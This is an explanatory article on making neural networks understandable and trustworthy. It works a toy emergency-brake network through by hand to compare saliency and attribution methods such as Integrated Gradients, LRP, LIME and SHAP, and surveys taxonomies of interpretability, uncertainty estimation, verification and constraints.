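# Making Neural Networks Understandable and Trustworthy: Saliency Maps, Rule-Based Hybrids, Uncertainty Estimation, Verification and Prior-Knowledge Constraints

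## What does it mean to make a neural network understandable, and what are the families of methods?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs come close to the answers people want. Neural networks recognise speech, classify medical images, write text and help to drive cars. Their builders choose the structure and the training procedure but do not write the steps that lead from an input to an output, and training produces a very long list of numbers. The field that tries to make sense of such systems is called interpretability or explainable artificial intelligence (XAI). *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed machines that would solve problems in a formal language people could follow. Work on making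 neural networks' decisions visible began in the 1990s, mostly for debugging, and European data protection law made the subject more important in 2018.

People want more than to understand a network. An engineer who has to approve an automatic brake may care less about how the network works than about whether it will fail on a wet road. Some methods address that concern directly by measuring a network's uncertainty, proving properties of it, or building known facts into it. People disagree about whether these methods belong in the same category as those that explain how a network works.

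### What a network computes

A network consists of units arranged in layers, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies each value from the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds the results together with a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum plus a constant, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

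A toy controller for a car's emergency brake is small enough to work through on paper. It has two inputs, the speed s and the distance d to the nearest obstacle, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, 2s − d)
- h2 = max(0, s + d − 1)
- y = h1 − h2

The car brakes if the braking score y exceeds 0.5. A fast car near an obstacle might have s = 0.8 and d = 0.3. Then h1 = max(0, 1.6 − 0.3) = 1.3 and h2 = max(0, 0.8 + 0.3 − 1) = 0.1. The score is 1.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, so the car brakes.

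This braking network has hand-picked weights, but a real network gets its weights by gradient descent. The procedure runs training examples through the network and measures the error with a loss function, for instance the squared difference between the output and the right answer. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the right score in the example above were 1.0. The loss would be (1.2 − 1.0)² = 0.04. The weight that carries h1 into the output is 1, and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is 2 × 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.52. With a step size of 0.1, changing only this weight lowers it to 0.948 and the output to about 1.13. Over millions of examples, adjusting all the weights this way shrinks the errors. The procedure records no reason for preferring 0.948 to 1 except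 that the error got smaller.

### Why nobody can read the weights as reasons

The finished weights alone don't show how a network responds to its inputs. In the braking network, the weights on speed are 2 and 1, both positive, but they don't establish that more speed always means more braking. Each ReLU is either on or off, so the network is four different formulas, and the inputs determine which one applies.

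| Units switched on | Condition | Score y | Change in y if s rises by 0.1 (same row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 only | 2s > d and s + d ≤ 1 | 2s − d | +0.2 |
| h1 and h2 | 2s > d and s + d > 1 | s − 2d + 1 | +0.1 |
| h2 only | 2s ≤ d and s + d > 1 | 1 − s − d | −0.1 |
| neither | 2s ≤ d and s + d ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, a faster car gets a lower braking score, which no designer would want. This does no harm because y is below zero there, so the car would not brake anyway. Speed has four different effects on the score, so no single weight can show how much it matters.

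The weights are also partly arbitrary. If we multiply everything that enters h2 by 10 and divide its output weight by 10, the second unit becomes max(0, 10s + 10d − 10) with an output weight of −0.1. At s = 0.8 and d = 0.3 this unit now gives 1, which contributes −0.1 to the score, as before. A reader who took big weights for important ones would now think that speed acts mainly through h2. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that scaling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number α, and its outgoing weights by 1/α, leaves the function unchanged. Swapping units within a layer also leaves it unchanged. A layer of n hidden units therefore has n free scale factors and n! possible orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*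 (2026). The braking network has two of each. For a layer of 100 units, the number of orderings has 158 digits. Deeper ReLU networks can have additional hidden symmetries, according to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025).

Size makes networks harder to understand. AlexNet, an image classifier that is small by present standards, has 62 million parameters. Examining whole units instead of single weights is of limited help, because individual units in large networks often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Access to the weights is therefore far from enough for understanding, a point Speith (2022) makes in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* when arguing against treating "transparent" and "understandable" as equivalent. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning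 in Physics* (2026) goes further and treats interpretability as mainly a property of a model's form, regardless of its parameter values.

### What counts as understanding

Interpretability has no agreed definition. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, require that a person can get explanations in terms from the relevant field, ideally as if-then rules. They accept the odd consequence that the Linux source code is interpretable, even if it would overwhelm any one developer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives more weight to size. One notion he distinguishes, simulatability, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. By that test, a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network, and the braking network passes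 easily. It seems best to treat interpretability as the degree to which a person can understand what a model has learned and why it gives an output.

A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied after training, whereas with built-in interpretability, the part people can understand computes the output. For example, as a post hoc explanation of the braking network, the rule "brake if s is greater than 0.25 + d/2" is exactly right whenever s + d is at most 1, but it can be wrong above that. At s = 0.9 and d = 0.8, the rule predicts braking, while the network computes 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3 and does not brake. If the engineers replaced the network with this rule, it might control the car badly, but it would accurately describe how the system decides when to brake.

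Most post hoc methods have the same weakness. They rely on approximations of the model instead of the model's own computation, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026). Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues for using models with built-in interpretability instead. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate, but Rudin disputes that this trade-off exists for most problems, given enough time and expertise.

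Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A local explanation covers one output. For example, at s = 0.8 and d = 0.3, the car brakes because h1 is large, which means the speed is high for the distance. A global explanation covers the whole model, as the four-row table does. Each row alone falls between the two, and Zhang and colleagues would call it semi-local.

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations has the most serious consequences. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it matches what the model computes. "The car brakes when an obstacle is close" is a plausible explanation of the braking network, but it is false. At s = 0.2 and d = 0 the score is 0.4, and the car rolls into the obstacle without braking. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), argue that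 confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions. It learns to sound like people explaining themselves, but the reasons it gives may not be the other model's actual reasons.

The US standards institute NIST makes the same distinction in different terms. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) require an explanation to be "meaningful" to its audience and, separately, to have "explanation accuracy". They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, since a system can make a wrong decision and still accurately explain how it reached that decision.

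### Five families and two wishes

Engineers use five broad families of methods. Researchers also study networks' internal computation, a line of work that older lists leave out.

| Family | What it needs | What it returns | What it claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and other feature attributions | A trained network and an input; often its gradients and a baseline (a reference input) | A score for each input element | These inputs mattered most to this output |
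| Hybrid models | A network and explicit rules, usually with named concepts to link them | An output together with the rules behind it | A person can check the steps that led to the output |
| Uncertainty estimation | A model that gives probabilities, or several models to compare; fresh data to check them against | A confidence, an error bar or a refusal to answer | Stated confidence matches how often the model is right |
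| Formal verification | All the weights, and a specification (an exact statement of the property) | A proof, a counterexample or no verdict | The property holds for every input in a stated set |
| Prior-knowledge constraints | A known fact in mathematical form, and control over design or training | A network that must obey the fact (hard constraint) or tends to (soft constraint) | The model respects what people already know |

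Each family of methods would address a different question about the braking network. A saliency map would estimate how much of the score of 1.2 comes from speed. In a rule-based hybrid, a readable rule might take over part of the decision. Uncertainty estimation would assess whether the sensor readings are unlike anything in the training data. Verification would check whether the car brakes at every speed of at least 0.9 when the distance is at most 0.5. With prior-knowledge constraints, the designers might have ruled out the third row of the earlier table, where more speed lowers the score.

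The first two questions are about why the network does what it does. An engineer could answer the other three well without learning that h1 and h2 exist. Understanding a model and being able to depend on it are separate goals. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, include both by treating trustworthiness as certification plus explanation, an idea they borrow from industries such as aviation. Certification requires the maker to demonstrate to an authority that a product behaves correctly before it enters service. Explanation is given afterwards whenever someone needs it, especially when an investigator has to account for unexpected behaviour.

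Lipton argues that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy even if no one can interpret it. People want interpretability when test scores don't capture everything they care about. One of his examples is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This was correct in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have received less care and the prediction would no longer have been true. Testing the model on more data from the same hospitals would not have revealed this problem, but examining what it had learned could have.

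Zhang and colleagues note that interpretability does not make a network more reliable or improve its performance, although it can help engineers detect a failure and find its cause. The braking network, for example, is completely understandable but still drives into obstacles at low speed. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, also distinguishes understanding from dependability in medical machine learning, where explainable AI competes with interpretability by design and with reliabilism, roughly the view that a good track record justifies trust even if we don't know how the model works internally.

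Uncertainty estimation, verification and constraints are thus mainly useful to people who want to depend on a model. Hybrid models help people both understand a model and depend on it, at least when their concepts mean what their names suggest. Saliency maps help people understand a model, but they are often treated as a reason to depend on it.

### Is all of it interpretability?

It is reasonable to put uncertainty estimation and explanation under one label. NIST's fourth principle of explainable AI, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that is shown an apple and should report that it finds no bird. This requires uncertainty estimation, which NIST thus treats as part of explanation. The Future of Life Institute, a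 nonprofit that commented on the draft, thought this principle was often neglected elsewhere and perhaps the most important of the four.

Some methods combine these techniques. Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, describe CLUE, which applies attribution to a model's uncertainty by identifying the input features responsible for it. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses verification tools to produce explanations. A proof about every input in a region also describes the model, more faithfully than most saliency maps can.

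However, the sources that argue for a wide view tend to distinguish these terms in their more careful passages. Bhatt and colleagues call uncertainty a form of transparency that complements explainability. They want it because an explanation of a model's behavior may not reveal whether the model is wrong. The NIST report lists reliability, robustness and safety alongside explainability, as separate properties of a trustworthy system. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) evaluates the understandability of explanations separately from their reliability. Lipton's older concern also applies. When a term covers several ideas, claims that a model is "interpretable" take on what he calls a quasi-scientific character, because nobody can say what would refute them.

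The disagreement is about whether knowing *that* a model will behave in some way counts as understanding it without knowing *why*. In ordinary speech it does not. A hospital that buys an "interpretable" system and receives only a well-calibrated percentage with each diagnosis has bought something useful, but has some reason to feel misled. The narrower use of the word is safer, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the other three families matter less.

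### How published surveys divide the field

Surveys divide the field in different ways. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems*, sort methods by the phase of development in which an engineer would use them. This scheme can include all five families because it groups methods by when they are useful, regardless of the kind of knowledge they produce.

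Zhang and colleagues survey interpretability in the narrow sense, leaving out work on robustness and on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a network fail. They classify methods along three dimensions. The first is whether a method is passive, working on a trained network, or active, changing the architecture or training to make the network easier to interpret. The second is the type of explanation, in rising order of explanatory power: similar examples, attribution to inputs, the meaning of hidden units, and logical rules. A saliency map ranks low on this scale because it is only a mask over an image, which the viewer has to interpret as "the model looked at this part". The third dimension runs from local to global. This arrangement reveals gaps, and when the survey appeared, there were far more passive methods than active ones.

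Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contained or proposed such schemes. He found four ways of building them: by how a method works, by what it produces, by a set of independent dimensions (as Zhang and colleagues do), or by a mixture. He also found several problems. Some names are misleading. For example, "explanation by simplification" means fitting a second, simpler model, which leaves the original as complicated as before. The papers disagree on which categories are important, and one lists more than 30 dimensions, too many for a useful overview. Categories that look mutually exclusive also overlap. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, could plausibly belong to all four of the lowest-level categories in the mixed schemes.

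Even papers with comparable categories may classify the same method differently. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both compute attributions. One survey classes DeepLIFT, but not integrated gradients, as a method that perturbs the input, and another does the reverse. As remedies, Speith suggests a combined taxonomy that allows a method several labels, a database of methods, and a decision tree for choosing among them.

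His criticism also applies to the five families, which mix a product (saliency maps), an activity (verification) and a design choice (constraints). The families also overlap, since a hybrid model whose rules can overrule the network imposes a hard constraint. The list helps distinguish the claims made for different methods, but it is a poor guide to classifying a new one.

Two works from November 2026 sort methods by strength of evidence instead. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose five tiers of requirements that a method must meet in order. The lowest requires an accurate model and a faithful, relevant explanation of it. Higher tiers require review by independent experts, stable results under small changes and tests on dozens of datasets, and the top tier requires new predictions that later experiments confirm. In their model study, on heart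 disease, biologists judged the method's findings blind, as in a clinical trial, with random findings mixed in, because an explanation that merely sounds good can persuade experts too. Their best-performing method is a variant of random forests, which are collections of decision trees. The methods for language models that they compare with it struggle at some tiers.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare four kinds of methods, arranged from correlation to causation. Behavioural methods look only at outputs. Input attribution identifies which inputs mattered, but not what the network did with them. Concept-based methods find or impose human-readable concepts inside the network. Mechanistic analysis must examine the network's internals and support causal claims by intervening on some part and observing what changes. A method that only detects a concept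 therefore becomes mechanistic once researchers use it to alter the model's behaviour. The comparison doesn't include uncertainty estimation, verification or constraints. However, Barez and colleagues list safety guarantees that hold beyond tested inputs among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis, and formal verification sets out to provide such guarantees for a stated set of inputs.

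## What does a saliency map show, and how is it computed?

When the input is a photograph, software usually draws the saliency scores as a heat map over it. The braking network has only two inputs, so its saliency map is a pair of numbers, and we can calculate each method's result by hand.

For a car with s = 0.9 and d = 0.6, h1 = 1.2 and h2 = 0.5, so the score is 0.7 and the car brakes. Common methods, all calculated correctly, give different answers about whether speed or distance mattered more for this score, and even about whether the distance raised or lowered it.

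### Slopes at a single point

The plain gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. Both hidden units are on here, so y = s − 2d + 1 and the gradient is (1, −2). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applies this calculation to image classifiers. Near a given image I, it approximates the class score as a weighted sum of pixel values, S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient. Each pixel's saliency is the largest absolute value of w among its three colour channels. Computing w takes one backward pass through the network.

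The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected them to lie on the object, and this was partly true. In a 2013 contest, they used the maps to draw boxes around objects and had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Their network had learned only from image labels.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of its input, which gives (0.9, −1.2), so distance looks dominant. These products are two of the three terms in s − 2d + 1, and the constant 1 belongs to neither input. They also show the effect of proportional changes, so a 10% longer distance would lower the score by 0.12 and a 10% higher speed would raise it by 0.09. The products make sharper maps than the gradient alone, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the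 photograph. A pixel with value 0 also always scores 0, so if black is 0, a black ball on a white background will be blank on the map even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

Raw gradient maps look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slopes of ReLU networks fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, and they found large swings between images that a person could not tell apart. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise ε added:

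SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∂S/∂x at x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²)

This measures the average slope in a neighbourhood instead of the slope at one point. Setting σ to 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The researchers judged these results by eye because they knew of no way to measure a map's quality, and judging by eye favours maps that look plausible.

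Adding noise also creates impossible inputs. With σ = 0.2, about 31% of the noisy copies of the braking example have a speed above 1, the top of the scale. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such inputs, and puts its share at about 12.6% in one experiment.

Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass so that each ReLU lets the signal through only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. In the braking network, the signal that reaches h2 is −1, so the method discards it and returns only the slopes of h1, (2, −1), leaving out the unit that lowered the score. A stricter variant in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) shows a pixel only if some path from it to the output has active units and positive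 slopes all the way. Under that rule, distance would get zero. Guided Backpropagation therefore shows where the evidence for an answer is, but it is a poor choice for finding evidence against it.

Guided Backpropagation also has trouble separating one class from another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph were nearly identical. Their alternative uses the structure of convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps Aᵏ of a late layer in two steps:

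- αₖ = the average, over all grid positions, of ∂y/∂Aᵏ, where y is the class score
- map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

A feature map gets a positive weight αₖ if stronger activity in it would, on average, raise the class score. The ReLU removes negative totals, which probably belong to other objects. The result shows, but only coarsely, which regions held evidence for this particular class. For the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The user has to choose the layer, and maps from earlier layers separate classes less well. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the coarse map by a Guided Backpropagation map to recover details such as a tiger cat's stripes, although those details come from a method that barely separated cats from dogs.

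### Slopes along a route

Gradient times input accounts for 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 of a score that is actually 0.7. Integrated Gradients, by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this gap by explaining a difference: why is the score 0.7 here, when it is something else at a reference input? The user chooses a baseline x′, and the method moves in a straight line from there to the real input x, adding up the slopes on the way:

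IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The route starts at s = 0 and d = 0, where the braking score is 0. For the first two thirds of the route, only h1 is on, so y = 2s − d. Speed rises by 0.6, which adds 1.2 to the score, and distance rises by 0.4, which subtracts 0.4. Then h2 switches on and the formula becomes y = s − 2d + 1. In the last third, speed adds 0.3 and distance subtracts another 0.4. The totals are 1.5 for speed and −0.8 for distance, which sum to exactly 0.7, so speed now looks dominant.

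Both results are correct. An engineer worried about faulty sensors needs the slopes at the actual input. If the sensor reads the distance as 0.7 instead of 0.6, the score falls to 0.5 and the car no longer brakes. The speed reading would have to be 0.2 too low to have the same effect. An engineer who wants to know how the score rose from 0 to 0.7 needs the sum along the route. Most of the route lies in a region where speed counts double, and the gradient at the actual input contains no information about that region.

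The choice of baseline matters just as much. At s = 0 and d = 0, the car is stationary and touching an obstacle, which is an odd way to represent having no reason to brake. A stationary car on a clear road, s = 0 and d = 1, seems more natural and also has a score of 0. With this baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes about 0.08 to speed and 0.62 to distance. The attribution for distance has changed sign because a distance of 0.6 lowers the score relative to touching an obstacle but raises it relative to a clear road. The attribution for speed is small because the path starts in a region where more speed lowers the score, which nearly cancels the increase later on the path.

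Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. Both braking baselines have a score near zero, but whether they convey an absence of signal is a matter of judgement. For images they use a black baseline, so black pixels get no attribution. Alternatives include a blurred copy of the image, the average image, and an average over many training examples. They usually need 20 to 300 gradient calculations to approximate the integral. They advise users to check that the attributions sum to the right total and to add steps if they do not.

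### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, treats the output score as a quantity to share out. It divides the score among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, until it reaches the input layer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, give the basic rule as

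Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the share that unit j received and zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times its weight into unit j. In the braking network, h1 receives 1.2 and h2 receives −0.5. The first unit computes 1.8 − 0.6, so it passes 1.8 to speed and −0.6 to distance.

The second unit computes 0.9 + 0.6 − 1, and LRP needs a rule for handling the −1, which is the unit's bias. If the bias receives a share of the relevance, speed gets −0.9 and distance −0.6 from this unit, and the totals are (0.9, −1.2), the same as gradient times input. If only the two inputs share the unit's relevance of −0.5, they get −0.3 and −0.2, and the totals are (1.5, −0.8), the same as Integrated Gradients from zero. Distance therefore looks dominant under the first rule, and speed under the second. LRP needs only one backward pass, but practitioners often use different rules for different layers, so the name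 "LRP" alone does not specify the calculation.

### Removing parts of the input

The remaining methods run the network on altered inputs and need no access to its gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced occlusion for image networks, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the score drops. In the braking example, replacing speed with 0 lowers the score from 0.7 to 0, and replacing distance with 0 raises it to 1.8, so the map is (0.7, −1.1). For images, the user chooses the patch's size, its colour and how far it moves each time. A 16 × 16 patch that moves 8 pixels at a time over a 224 × 224 image requires 729 runs. Because occlusion removes only one part at a time, it can overlook duplicates. If either of two traffic lights is enough for a network to recognise a junction, covering one changes the score little, so both may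 look unimportant.

*RISE* (2018) covers many random parts of the image at once. It generates coarse random masks, enlarges them to the size of the image, shifts them slightly and runs the network on each masked copy. A pixel's score is

aᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ M) Mᵢ] / E[Mᵢ]

where M is a mask and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows, this is simply the average prediction when the pixel stays visible, if we ignore the soft edges that come from enlarging the masks. For the braking network, with each input visible half the time, speed gets (1.8 + 0.7)/2 = 1.25 and distance gets (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35. The 0.35 doesn't mean that distance supports braking. The average over all masks is 0.625, so the score is usually lower when the distance is visible. RISE scores are only meaningful relative to one another, and they depend on the number of masks, their coarseness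 and how much they hide.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides random subsets of the features, gives more weight to samples that resemble the original, and finds the simple model g that best imitates the network on them. In symbols, g minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where π(z) is the weight of sample z and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the attributions. The braking network has only four possible samples, with scores of 0 (both inputs hidden), 1.8 (speed alone), 0 (distance alone) and 0.7. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, LIME returns (1.25, −0.55). If the weight falls tenfold for every hidden input, it returns (0.8, −1.0), and distance becomes dominant. The definition of "near" is therefore part of the answer. The cost is one run per sample, often many for images.

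SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its weights from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Features are the players, and the payoff v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present. For n features, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

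where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. In words, SHAP adds the features one by one in every possible order and averages how much the score changes when feature i arrives. In the braking network, if speed arrives first it adds 1.8 and distance then takes away 1.1. If distance arrives first it changes nothing, and speed then adds 0.7. The averages are 1.25 and −0.55.

With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, and beyond about 20 features exact calculation is generally infeasible. Software usually samples the sets, for instance with a LIME-style regression whose weights lead to Shapley values. The more important choice is how to define "absent". An absent speed could be 0, the average speed of all cars, or the average speed of cars at this distance from an obstacle. Sarpong and Commey report that this choice is still disputed. Drawing values without regard to the other features tests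 the network on combinations that never occur, such as a fast car touching an obstacle. Drawing values that match the other features can give credit to an input merely because it is correlated with one the network uses.

### Completeness, linearity and uniqueness

Nobody has a list of correct attributions to test these methods against, so researchers have defined properties that a good attribution should have and designed methods to satisfy them. The most important is completeness, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, so here they must sum to 0.7.

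| Method and setting | Speed | Distance | Sum | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 1.03 | −1.96 | −0.93 | about 50 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 20 to 300 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 1) | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 20 to 300 |
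| LRP, bias takes a share | 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 | 1 |
| LRP, inputs share everything | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Occlusion with 0 | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.4 | 1 per patch position |
| RISE, half visible | 1.25 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 1 per mask |
| LIME, tenfold weights | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | 1 per sample |
| SHAP with 0 | 1.25 | −0.55 | 0.7 | up to 2ⁿ |

Completeness lets researchers report attributions as shares of a prediction. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%. But completeness fixes only the total, not how it is divided among the inputs. If the total is 0.7, an attribution of 100 for speed and −99.3 for distance would also be complete.

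Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. The braking score is h1 − h2. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1.8, −0.6) for h1 and (0.3, 0.2) for h2. Subtracting the second from the first gives (1.5, −0.8), which matches the attributions for the braking score.

A third property, sensitivity, has two parts. A feature that the function ignores must get zero attribution, and if the input and baseline differ in only one feature but have different scores, that feature must get nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails the second part. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and the output differs from its value at the baseline x = 0.

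Implementation invariance means that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey say that LRP has this property under its standard rules, but Sundararajan and colleagues show two equivalent networks for which LRP gives different attributions, so it's safer to assume that LRP lacks it.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that has these properties and also gives identical scores to inputs that play identical roles. Others found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, then proved uniqueness under four different sets of properties. Lundberg and Lee have a separate uniqueness theorem for Shapley values, which doesn't conflict with these results because it starts from different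 requirements.

For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller value along the path from baseline to input, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) criticise the whole approach. They prove that for smooth functions, any method with completeness, linearity and the first part of sensitivity must equal the gradient times (x − x′), plus the attribution of a remainder from the function's curvature. With one further continuity condition, they can bound the remainder, and it vanishes if the function is linear. They suggest that every such method may therefore share the known faults of gradient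 times input, such as its tendency to trace edges in a picture. They would keep only one of the three properties, linearity.

The decomposition still works for the braking network, which has a kink instead of smooth curvature. Integrated Gradients from zero differs from gradient times input by (0.6, 0.4), which sums to the missing 1.0 and comes entirely from h2 switching on along the path from zero. In a network with many thousands of such units, the remainder may not be small, so the theorem is a weaker criticism than it first appears.

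### Taxonomies by assumption and by question

Sarpong and Commey's survey organises the field around five choices built into attribution methods, which users are often not told about. The braking results contain an example of each. The two rows for Integrated Gradients differ in their *reference*. SHAP differs from Integrated Gradients in its *path*, because it replaces the straight line with an average over routes that change one input at a time. The *value function* defines what an absent feature means in SHAP. The *perturbation distribution* determines which altered inputs count as near in LIME, and the *conservation rule* determines how LRP treats the bias. The survey concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

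It also concludes that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. That is slightly too strong, because gradient times input and Integrated Gradients from zero would agree on the braking network if it were a single weighted sum. Their disagreement therefore shows that the function's gradient changes somewhere between the baseline and the input, which an engineer can learn from if both settings are recorded.

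The five choices don't specify which output the map should explain. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead classify maps by whether the user's question is pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether it concerns a single class or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients are normally pointwise and concern one class, although people often have an alternative in mind.

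A contrastive question compares the model's answer with an alternative answer, whereas a baseline is an alternative input. Linearity makes contrastive maps easy to compute, because the map for the husky score minus the shih-tzu score is the difference between the maps for the two scores. Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so the probability of "husky" can rise just because the score of another class falls. A map of the probability therefore mixes evidence for huskies with evidence against the other classes, even if the user didn't intend a contrast, while a map of the raw score does not.

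### From pixels to words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient methods work on embeddings as they do on pixels. Integrated Gradients scores every number in an embedding, and adding up these scores gives one score per token without changing the total across the text.

For text, the baseline is harder to justify than a black image is for pictures. Sundararajan and colleagues set all embeddings to zero, which corresponds to no actual text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero can stand for an unimportant word. In a translation from English to German, they found that "morgen" depended mostly on "morning" and "und" on "and", though the calculation took 100 to 1,000 steps. A network that predicted what type of answer a question called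 for sensibly relied on "how many" to predict a number, but it also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, an accidental pattern that a developer would want to know about.

A model that writes text produces one token at a time, and each token has its own map. For an answer of 200 tokens, Integrated Gradients with 100 steps takes 20,000 backward passes, unless the user first combines the tokens' scores into one number. Contrastive questions, such as why the model wrote one word instead of another, suit these models well.

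Removal methods also work on text, where they hide words instead of image patches. Instead of choosing a patch colour, the user chooses whether to delete a word or replace it with a blank. Exact SHAP considers every subset of the words, and a 20-word sentence has more than a million. Grad-CAM has no direct equivalent in models without convolutional feature maps.

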